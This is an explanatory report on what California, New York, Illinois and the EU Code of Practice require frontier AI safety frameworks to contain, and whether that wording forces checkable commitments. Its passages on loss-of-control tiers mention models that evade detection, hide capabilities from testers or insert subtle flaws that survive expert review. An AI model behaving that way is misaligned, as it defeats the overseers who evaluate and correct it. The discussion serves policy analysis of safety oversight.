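# Legal Content Requirements for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks and Whether They Prevent Vagueness

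## Frontier safety frameworks and the laws that say what they must contain

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it checks its most capable models for severe dangers and what it does when it finds them. These dangers include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and models escaping their developer's control. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to have frameworks that cover a list of subjects. The European Union has a comparable list, and New York and Illinois have passed their own. It is not yet clear whether these lists make companies write specific commitments. This matters because the US state laws hold a company to whatever its framework promises, so a vague framework places few obligations on it.

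Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Its framework might set a threshold, meaning a level of capability that changes what the company must do. The model would reach this threshold if it gave people with a biology degree but no laboratory experience enough help to draw up a workable production plan. To test this, forty such people attempt the plan, half with the model and half with only a search engine, and specialists grade the results without knowing which group produced them. If the model's group does clearly better, the company applies two safeguards. It releases the model only behind a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, and it secures the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model without the filter.

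A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, while a model report covers one model and gives its test results. Companies often publish model reports as "system cards".

According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of the frameworks and found their quality poor, with commitments so vague that a reader would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

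California's legislators had already reached a similar view. They wrote in their act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient", and that it had to become "mandatory, standardized, and objective". New York's legislators later adopted the same finding almost word for word.

### Two duties

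Under the act's central provision, available in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer in California must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The words "comply with" create an adherence duty, which requires the developer to follow its own framework. The provision also sets a content requirement, under which the framework must describe the developer's approach to each of ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, and the risks of the company's internal use of its own models.

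An adherence duty on its own rewards vague writing. If a company promises to hold back any model that breaks into a test network twice in ten tries, a state attorney general could prove that it broke the promise. A breach is almost impossible to prove if the company promises only "appropriate testing", because nearly any conduct fits the words. Each number its lawyers delete from the draft therefore lowers the company's legal risk, even if its engineers change nothing. A content requirement could counter this incentive. It stops the company from leaving a subject out, but it rules out platitudes only if the law demands a real description of each subject. The floor of a content requirement is the least detailed framework that satisfies it. If that floor is one bland sentence under each of ten headings, the requirement does little more than prevent omissions.

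Fear of penalties cannot be the only cause of vagueness, since frameworks were already vague before any statute bound developers to them. California's law also reduces the risk of making a precise promise, because a developer that regrets one can rewrite it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) counts this kind of publicity among the law's merits, on the grounds that developers can no longer quietly abandon their commitments as models grow more capable or competition increases. This is a real improvement on the voluntary arrangement, but it protects only commitments definite enough for somebody to notice when they are dropped.

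California has yet to settle how much detail it will require in frameworks. *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), lists the level of detail among the design choices the state faces as it begins to implement the law. Under the approach the study describes, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. Public bodies can do this only if the claims are specific enough to check.

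### Who must write a framework, and from when

California's Senate Bill 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Only "large frontier developers" must have a safety framework. These are companies that have trained or started to train such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

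The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading its developer's or user's control; or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight. This wording seems to exclude a model that only advises a human hacker, though it may cover one that advises a human bomb-maker.

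New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with one that closely follows California's. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same ten subjects, but it requires developers to describe them "in detail". The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, for models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

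Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It was the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the section on frameworks opens with "Beginning January 1, 2028". From the start of 2027, large developers' obligations include giving the state a disclosure statement with their names, addresses, owners and contacts. Illinois copied California's definition of a large developer and its list of ten subjects that a framework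 must cover.

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the large-scale risks of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (DLA Piper, 2025), a tenth of the American figure. It has no revenue test. Providers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. One way they can show compliance is by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs its Safety and Security chapter (the Code, for short) commits to writing a "Safety and Security Framework" with the contents the chapter specifies. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises both signatories and non-signatories.

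As of early December 2026, two of these lists are in operation, California's and the Code's. New York's will take effect in a matter of weeks, and Illinois's in more than a year.

### What the companies published

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. It uses a tiered system to judge how advanced a model's capabilities are. Anthropic uses the framework to comply with SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains as a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best practice should be.

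OpenAI made the same split. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, and in the announcement OpenAI (2026) called its existing Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI presents the new document both as its framework under the California act and as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code, so European regulators can expect a fuller text than the public gets. OpenAI also writes that it designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements".

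If the compliance document is the framework in the legal sense, the duty to comply applies to that document, and breaking a promise made only in the voluntary one is probably not a breach of the duty. California separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Even so, a company has an obvious reason to put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary document.

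Google kept to one document, version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17. It grew out of earlier voluntary versions, and its overview names no statute that it is meant to satisfy. The closest reference is a footnote linking to Anthropic's SB 53 announcement. Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework on April 8, 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". Meta released a report on its Muse Spark model with the new framework.

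The other large developers had frameworks before the California act took effect. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes xAI's Risk Management Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which has the same name as OpenAI's. All three companies were among the twelve that METR counted in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

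### Three levels of specificity

A sentence in a framework can merely name a subject, describe a process, or make a checkable commitment. These three levels allow a finer comparison with the legal requirements than "vague" and "precise" do. The following examples show how an invented company might write about testing for cyber risk at each level.

- "We assess our frontier models for offensive cyber capabilities."
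- "Before major releases, our security team runs automated hacking exercises and expert attack simulations, and senior leaders weigh the results when they decide on deployment."
- "Before any model goes to customers, we give it ten attempts, with its safeguards off, to take over a simulated company network of 30 machines. If it succeeds twice or more, we do not release it until an outside firm has spent 100 hours trying, and failing, to make the safeguarded version do the same."

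The first sentence only names a subject. A company would break it by running no cyber tests, but a single feeble test would satisfy it. The second specifies who does what, so an outsider could catch a company that skipped the exercises altogether. But it attaches no consequence to any result. If the model took over the network on every attempt, senior leaders could consider that and release it the next morning without breaking the commitment. The company also decides which releases are "major". The third sentence ties a result to an action, so someone with the test logs and the release date could check whether the company complied.

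A commitment is checkable if an outsider who knew the facts could tell whether the company had kept it. It can be checkable even if outsiders can't get those facts, for example because the company never releases the logs. A checkable commitment also need not be strict. Changing "twice or more" to "all ten times" would make the sentence much less useful but just as easy to check. Numbers help, but a commitment can be checkable without them. "We will never publish the weights of a model that crosses this threshold" is clear as long as the threshold is. Small qualifiers do more damage than missing numbers. Adding "where appropriate" before "we do not release it" would make the third sentence no more checkable than the second.

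Real frameworks mix the three. Google's account of its internal governance mentions clearly defined responsibilities and "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures", but names no committee or job title, so it does little more than name the subject. OpenAI writes that before deployment it compares a model's test results with performance levels fixed in advance. That describes a process, since the passage gives neither the tests nor the levels, and the final determination rests on "a holistic judgment". Google also commits to reviewing its framework at least once a year, which anyone with access to its records could check. But this commitment adds very little, because California already requires every large developer to review its framework annually.

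## How the laws word the duty to describe

The ten subjects that all three state laws require come from California's act. In the enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches all of the following":

1. Building national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into the framework.
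2. Defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk.
3. Applying mitigations based on the results of those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of mitigations as part of any decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.
5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations.
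6. Updating the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update, and deciding when a modified model needs fresh disclosures.
7. Securing unreleased model weights against tampering or theft by insiders and outsiders.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone.
9. Setting up internal governance to make sure that the company carries out these processes.
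10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

### What "describes how" requires

The introductory phrase sets the standard for all ten answers. The developer must describe *how* it approaches each subject, so a sentence that only names the subject arguably falls short. On a strict reading, the developer must at least describe a process.

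A duty to describe how a developer "approaches" a subject does not require it to name a test result that would make it delay a release. The verb is also easy to satisfy. A company could write that it approaches cyber testing "through a mix of automated and expert methods, in light of the evolving science". That sentence would describe how the company approaches the subject, but no set of test logs could show it to be false.

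The legislature wrote more exact requirements elsewhere in the same section. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the release date, the languages the model supports and a summary of the results of its risk assessments. A company can't meet those requirements by describing an approach. Part of the difference is justified because a framework covers models that the company has not built yet and can't contain their results. But a company can state in advance what it will do if it gets a certain result, and the act does not require that.

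A state lawyer who wanted a stricter minimum standard would start from the act's definition of a framework: "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A protocol is ordinarily a set of steps that somebody can follow. The developer must also "comply with" its framework, and each transparency report must summarize the steps the developer took to fulfill "the requirements of the frontier AI framework". Those provisions make sense only if frameworks contain requirements. The lawyer could therefore argue that ten paragraphs of aspiration are not a framework, and so are not the "compliant document" that developers must publish under the penalty clause, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025).

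This argument looks sound against the emptiest documents, but it would not help the state much against others. A company can follow or break a requirement such as "Our safety team reviews every test report before deployment," but that requirement does not limit what the team decides.

### Whether a company may answer "none"

A company might also respond to a heading by writing that it does not do what the heading describes. This would probably satisfy the heading on outside assessors. The act does not separately require developers to hire them, and the transparency report must give "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which could be zero. A developer that wrote "we do not currently use third parties" would have described its approach to using them. It could not skip the heading, because the framework must cover all ten. On this subject, the list therefore works as a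 disclosure rule. A company can choose not to use outside assessors, but it must make that embarrassing admission publicly.

Whether a developer must have thresholds is harder to determine. The wording "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" suggests that the developer uses some. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", which makes tiers optional but implies that thresholds themselves are required. The item on mitigations depends on the results of the threshold assessments, so a developer without thresholds would have nothing to write there either. The drafters could also have made the thresholds item conditional, as they did when they required developers to cover "any criteria that trigger updates", which allows for a developer that has no such criteria.

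The act probably requires a large developer to have at least one threshold, although a company could argue that "used" means "used, if any" and that its experts judge each model case by case. But this requirement does little for the public, because the act does not specify what a threshold must look like. A company could set its threshold at the point where, in its own judgment, a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which would repeat the statute without adding anything measurable.

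### The specificity clause in the vetoed bill

California's legislature had already passed a much more demanding standard in Senate Bill 1047, which cleared both chambers in August 2024 but was vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom. The law firm Goodwin calls it a stricter version of SB 53 in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The bill's final text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a developer to have a "safety and security protocol" before training a model above certain computing and cost thresholds. The protocol would have had to state its requirements "in an objective manner and with sufficient detail and specificity" for "the developer or a third party" to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them.

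This comes close to a legal definition of a checkable commitment. A promise to test "where appropriate" would not have met this standard. Because of the word "or", a company might have argued that its protocol was specific enough if its own staff could tell whether they had followed it, even if outsiders could not. The phrase "in an objective manner" weakens that reading, as does the bill's requirement of a yearly independent audit from 2026, since the auditor would have been a third party judging whether the company had followed its protocol.

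A promise can be checkable but weak, so SB 1047 also set a standard for the protections themselves. The protocol had to specify protections that, if successfully implemented, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of mass casualties and comparable harms. It also had to describe six other items "in detail", including the conditions for shutting a model down completely and the procedure for changing the protocol.

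SB 53 contains neither the specificity clause nor the requirement of substance. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, dates the amendments that created the present act to September 5, 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed it. City & State New York (2025) reported that the bill became law after significant changes at the urging of AI developers. A company accused of vagueness could use this history in its defense, since legislators who had voted for a specificity clause in 2024 left it out in 2025 and so presumably meant to require less. A vetoed bill is weak evidence of what a later statute means, but the state would need to answer this argument.

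### New York adds "in detail"

New York's law began closer to SB 1047 and ended closer to SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used SB 1047's term, "safety and security protocol", and several of its verbs. The protocol had to "specify" reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, "describe" reasonable cybersecurity protections, and "describe in detail" the procedure for testing models. Because the protections had to be reasonable, a developer that fully and exactly described weak cybersecurity would still have failed to comply.

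Governor Kathy Hochul then opened negotiations with a proposal that was nearly verbatim SB 53, and, according to City & State New York, the two sides settled on the California text with a few changes to strengthen it. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, quote her approval message, which faulted the June bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and promised frameworks with "standardized criteria". The amendment addressed her complaint about the law's clarity by standardizing the headings, but it set no criteria for judging what a company writes under them.

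Legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and the second chamber passed it on March 11, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, a framework must be one that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles all of the following". The ten subjects beneath match California's except for a missing hyphen and a cross-reference. The governing phrase differs in two places:

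| | How full a description | Verb for the company's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| California | "describes how" | "approaches" |
| New York | "describes in detail how" | "handles" |

The words "in detail" should rule out a single bland sentence, which a company could call a description but would have trouble calling a detailed one. The change of verb may also matter, because an approach can be an attitude or an intention, while "handles" suggests conduct. A New York framework should therefore report what the company actually does. The amended text extends the requirement for detail to cybersecurity, which the June bill required developers only to "describe", but it drops the word "reasonable".

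The phrase "in detail" is weak because the law sets no measure for it. SB 1047 required enough detail for someone to ascertain compliance. Without a test of that kind, a company can substitute length for precision. It could write six detailed pages about its review committee's membership, its calendar and the papers it receives, without making a checkable commitment about which findings would lead the company to refuse a release.

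Law firms have focused more on the similarities between the state laws. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the scope and substance of all three "very similar", and Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* identifies two differences in scope, New York's exemption for academic institutions and its limit to models with some connection to the state. These descriptions are fair but incomplete. The New York State Senate's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, repeats the words "describe in detail how they handle" and presents New York's law as going beyond California's.

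New York's extra words could have effects outside the state. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws to act as a de facto national standard because developers deploy the same models everywhere. From January 1, 2027, a company that keeps one framework for the whole country must make it meet New York's wording, which is the most demanding. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act, and it could apparently use them to define "in detail".

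### Illinois keeps California's verbs and adds an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly went back to "describes how the large frontier developer approaches". A separate bill before it used a stronger phrase, defining a safety and security protocol as one that "describes in detail" its subjects.

Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of compliance with its whole section on frameworks. That section includes the content requirement as well as the duty to follow the framework, so the auditor has to consider whether the framework really describes how the company approaches each subject. California and New York do not require an outsider to make that judgment every year. The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. But auditors have only California's phrase to work from, with no guidance on how full a description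 must be, so a cautious auditor may accept any paragraph that addresses its heading.

### The EU Code mixes high-level descriptions with justifications

Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists what European frameworks must contain. Its wording varies from item to item, and at first sight it requires less than New York does. It first calls for "a high-level description" of the signatory's processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, then sets out specific items.

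| Subject | What the framework must contain |
|---|---|
| Trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life | "description and justification" |
| Criteria for accepting a risk, including risk tiers | "description and justification" |
| Safeguards needed once a model reaches each tier | "high-level description" |
| When the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far | Estimates, with reasons, assumptions and uncertainties |
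| Influence of governments and other outsiders on decisions to proceed | Description of "whether and, if so, by what process" |
| Responsibility for managing systemic risk | Description of how the company allocates it |
| Updates to the framework | Description of the process |

The word "justification" is the clearest advance on the state laws. A signatory must give reasons for its tiers, which a reviewer can dispute. A California developer must explain why it changed a threshold, but not why it chose the original one. The American lists don't require timeline estimates either. If a company forecasts that it will have a more dangerous model within a year, events can prove it wrong, although it may give the forecast as a range or a probability distribution.

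The Code is also clearer about when a signatory may answer "none". The words "whether and, if so" allow a signatory to report that governments have no influence on its decisions. The requirement for acceptance criteria has no similar wording, so a signatory must have such criteria.

The table's weak entry is the one on safeguards, the part of a framework where a company commits to action. "Enhanced deployment protections" might pass as a high-level description of them. It is also unclear how much the general sentence requires. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for signatories and marked which passages it derived from that sentence and which from the numbered items or the AI Act. The outline includes headings on readiness for serious incidents and on record keeping, which the numbered items do not mention. A less thorough company could cover the same sentence in a page.

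The Code also discourages vagueness by having signatories commit to creating a "state-of-the-art" framework and keeping it at that level. The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" and places it beyond best practice, which means the methods that providers accept as the best available. The minimum standard for each signatory therefore rises as the field advances. If several developers publish measurable thresholds for biological risk, a rival that defines its risk tiers only with adjectives will have trouble calling its framework state-of-the-art. The standard could be very demanding, since the typical framework in the 2025 grading fell far below the best practice of its peers.

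A signatory could respond that the term concerns the quality of its risk management, and that a short document can outline excellent methods. The Code partly addresses this argument. One recital provides that documentation and reporting should be detailed in proportion to the risk, so brevity is harder to justify for more dangerous models. Another calls for interpreting every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Signatories must also assess their adherence to their framework at least once a year after a model reaches the market and record any failures, which is hard to do if the framework is too vague to violate.

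The Code also imposes duties of its own. A signatory with a vague framework must still carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. Some of the Code's terms are more exact than most company documents. For instance, the glossary defines "non-state external threats" as operations by attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Signatories also have to keep detailed descriptions of their model evaluations and safety mitigations and give them to the AI Office on request. The European regulator therefore loses less information when a framework is high-level than an American attorney general would.

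### What the public may not see

The state laws require developers to publish the framework itself but let them redact parts of it. Under SB 53, a redaction must be "necessary" to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, the developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the redacted text for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

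It is less clear who can check that a redaction was necessary. SB 1047 would have given the state attorney general the full protocol on request. SB 53's provisions on frameworks and redactions contain no such right, so the attorney general would presumably have to obtain the text through an investigation or a lawsuit. New York's new office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. In Illinois the auditor gets the unredacted versions, though the company can require the auditor to read them on the company's premises and take no copies.

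The redaction rule gives companies another reason to write vaguely. A developer that describes its measures for protecting model weights and then redacts them must explain the redactions publicly and keep the original, which investigators might later read. If it instead writes "we maintain strong security" and keeps the measures in an internal manual, it has nothing to redact or explain. A framework without redactions may therefore just contain nothing sensitive enough to redact.

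The Code requires signatories to disclose more to the regulator than to the public. A signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework, and to any update, within five business days of approving it. It must publish a summarized version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it may leave out material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary if all its models qualify under the Code's criteria as similarly safe as, or safer than, reference models.

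A vague public summary is therefore poor evidence that the full European framework is vague. A vague public document is much better evidence about the American framework, because the state laws require companies to publish the framework itself. OpenAI uses one public document as both its European summary and its American framework. If the version it gives the AI Office contains exact thresholds that the public document lacks, European officials can compare the company's conduct with those thresholds, while California can probably hold OpenAI only to the looser public text.

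## Capability thresholds and risk tiers

Thresholds are the most important of the ten subjects on California's list because much of the rest of a framework depends on them. If a company never decides when a model has become dangerous, it has no fixed point at which it must add safeguards, bring in outside testers or delay a release. If content requirements can make any part of a framework precise, they should make the thresholds precise.

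California's item on "defining and assessing thresholds" lets each company choose the form of its thresholds, so a single threshold described only in qualitative terms would probably satisfy it. The item also required nothing new of the leading developers. In August 2024, more than a year before the act became law, every policy that METR studied already used capability thresholds.

The Code asks for much more. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must define risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies, and the tiers must meet three conditions:

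- They describe what a model can do, although the signatory may also use risk estimates or the model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive.
- They are measurable.
- They include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

If a framework did not have to include a tier that the model has not reached, a developer could pass its top tier and have no further point at which the framework required it to act. The signatory must also justify its tiers and leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that miss some of a model's capabilities.

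A signatory may use other criteria for a risk that tiers do not suit, unless it is one of the four risks the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers. A company could argue that capability tiers do not suit an environmental risk it had identified, but it would have to write tiers for manipulation even if they suited that risk just as poorly.

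### Forecasts of the next tier

The Code's timeline estimates for reaching a new highest tier apply to every risk that has tiers. For example, a signatory might estimate a 60 percent chance that its models will pass its second cyber tier by the end of June. If they don't, that alone would not prove the forecast wrong, because it allowed a 40 percent chance of that outcome. But a regulator that collected such forecasts for several years could see whether a company's models kept reaching dangerous levels sooner than the company expected.

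A signatory may draw on forecasts produced with other companies. Under the Code, information about future developments is subject to change, so a signatory can revise a forecast without breaking a promise. A prediction about tier 3 can be checked only if the tier is defined clearly enough to tell when a model has reached it.

### What "measurable" could mean

The Code's glossary does not define "measurable". On the strictest reading, a tier must be defined by a numerical threshold on a test. On a looser reading, a description in words is enough if an experiment could settle whether a model fits it. A company might even argue that a tier is measurable if its experts can agree on which models belong there, but almost any tier would meet that standard.

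The middle reading seems most defensible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also allows that a measurable condition can be qualitative. The Code's measure on estimating risk expressly accepts qualitative scores such as "moderate" or "critical". The measure on tiers contains no such permission, and a regulator could cite that omission in favor of a stricter reading.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a cyber tier that would satisfy the strictest reading. The tier addresses the concern that a model could carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than hiring human experts would cost. METR makes this testable by placing a model in the tier when it can solve, with 50 percent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

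To apply this threshold, a company would time human experts on a set of challenges and select those that take the median expert about eight hours. It would then run the model on those challenges many times, with the best tools and prompts the company could devise. If the model succeeded at least half the time, it would have reached the tier.

The reliability figure matters as much as the eight hours because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of success, five attempts give about a 97 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that misunderstands a target may fail in the same way every time. Even so, if a company required 90 percent reliability, its tier would take effect only once models were much more dangerous.

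The company would still choose the challenges, the experts and the amount of computing power the model gets, and any of these choices could change a borderline result. But a reviewer with the logs could see the choices and rerun the test. METR offers its tiers as examples that developers need not adopt, and warns that its descriptions "do not always describe how each tier is measured or measurable". METR specializes in evaluating AI models, so its difficulty in describing measurable tiers suggests that the Code's condition is hard to meet in good faith.

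### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a heading for each of the Code's four named risks. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" and says they incorporate "risk estimates and other suitable metrics", a phrase that comes almost unchanged from Measure 4.1.

The cyber tiers contain no figures. Tier 2 covers a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Two competent testers could get the same results from the same attacks and still disagree about whether the targets were reasonably hardened. Tier 3 is more precise. It covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or that can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. An outsider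 with the logs could check whether a human had helped, but would have to guess how many systems count as "many".

Tier 1, the lowest tier, is very wide. A model could go from being no more useful than public resources to giving "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" using known methods, and still be in Tier 1.

The CBRN tiers come closer to being measurable. A model reaches tier 2 if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the model must help more than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is sensible because a comparison with whatever is public today would include other companies' chatbots, and each new model might seem to add little even as the total danger grew. With these definitions,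 a company could run a trial in which some novices use the model and others use only 2021 tools. But the framework doesn't specify what result would count as "meaningful", so the trial alone couldn't establish whether a model has reached the tier.

Tier 3 covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or one that can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat through connected equipment, without human intervention. A demonstration could show whether a model meets the second condition. OpenAI's examples are less helpful, because a tier 1 model may already give "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters", which sounds like what a novice would need. The framework has no separate tiers for nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI explains that it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

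OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory" except where they concern AI self-improvement. This exception is puzzling, because none of the three tiers mentions self-improvement. A tier 1 model completes multi-step tasks but falls short of human experts. A tier 2 model roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control.

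A model that belonged in tier 3 might hide this from its testers. Testers can partly solve this problem by telling a model to hide something they already know about. One of OpenAI's examples for tier 2, a model that inserts subtle flaws that survive expert review, would work as such a test. But the framework does not specify how many flaws must survive or how many experts must miss them.

OpenAI's "Harmful manipulation" section defines no risk tiers, although OpenAI writes there that "this risk tier" may change substantially and calls its approach exploratory. California doesn't require a tier for manipulation, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover it, but the Code does. If the version OpenAI gave the AI Office also lacks tiers for manipulation, it does not meet Measure 4.1.

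The three levels of specificity need a small adjustment for thresholds. At the lowest level, a framework only names the risk. At the middle level, it describes the relevant capabilities. At the highest level, it gives a condition that an outsider could apply using the test results.

| Risk | What OpenAI published | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three tiers in words, with examples | Middle |
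| CBRN | Three tiers, with a defined user and baseline in tier 2 | Middle, with parts close to the highest |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Middle, but provisional |
| Harmful manipulation | A heading and an explanation | Lowest |

A checkable commitment needs both a measurable tier and an action the company will take when a model reaches it. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but it doesn't tie a particular action to any tier. Its framework also contains no forecasts and doesn't place any existing model in a tier, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI has met the Code's condition about an unreached tier.

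### Reasons to leave the numbers out

OpenAI has a reasonable defense, because the science of testing models for these dangers is immature. AiNews reported that even Anthropic still has difficulty determining when its models cross its thresholds. A model might pass a test only because it is good at that kind of test, or a dangerous model might fail because the testers used poor prompts. OpenAI writes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Judgment can also be more cautious than a fixed rule. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

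These are good reasons for leaving the final decision to judgment, but they don't explain why the numbers are missing. The performance levels that OpenAI sets in advance are presumably numerical. It could publish them as triggers for closer investigation and still let its experts make the final decision.

On manipulation, OpenAI prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The case for this is strong for influence operations. A laboratory test of a model's persuasiveness may reveal little about election interference, which depends on the operators' accounts, their audience and how often they repeat a message. A company can only see such a campaign once people are using the model. But monitoring can't help a company decide whether to release the model, and Measure 4.1 exists to guide that decision. The Code also requires monitoring separately, so it is hard to read monitoring as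 a substitute for tiers.

The fuller text that OpenAI must give the AI Office may also contain numbers, forecasts and manipulation tiers. OpenAI could fairly leave a forecast out of the public summary, since the expected date of its next dangerous model could reveal its product plans. A general description of manipulation tiers seems less likely to reveal a secret. OpenAI cannot point to a fuller text in California, where the public document is the framework itself.

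### Other companies' thresholds

Other companies also tend to describe risk in words rather than numbers, as OpenAI does. Every company assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used terms such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

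The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes four other companies' thresholds in enough detail to compare them.

| Company and version | Thresholds | Use of numbers | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Two tiers for each of four risks | Mainly qualitative | Two exploratory tiers |
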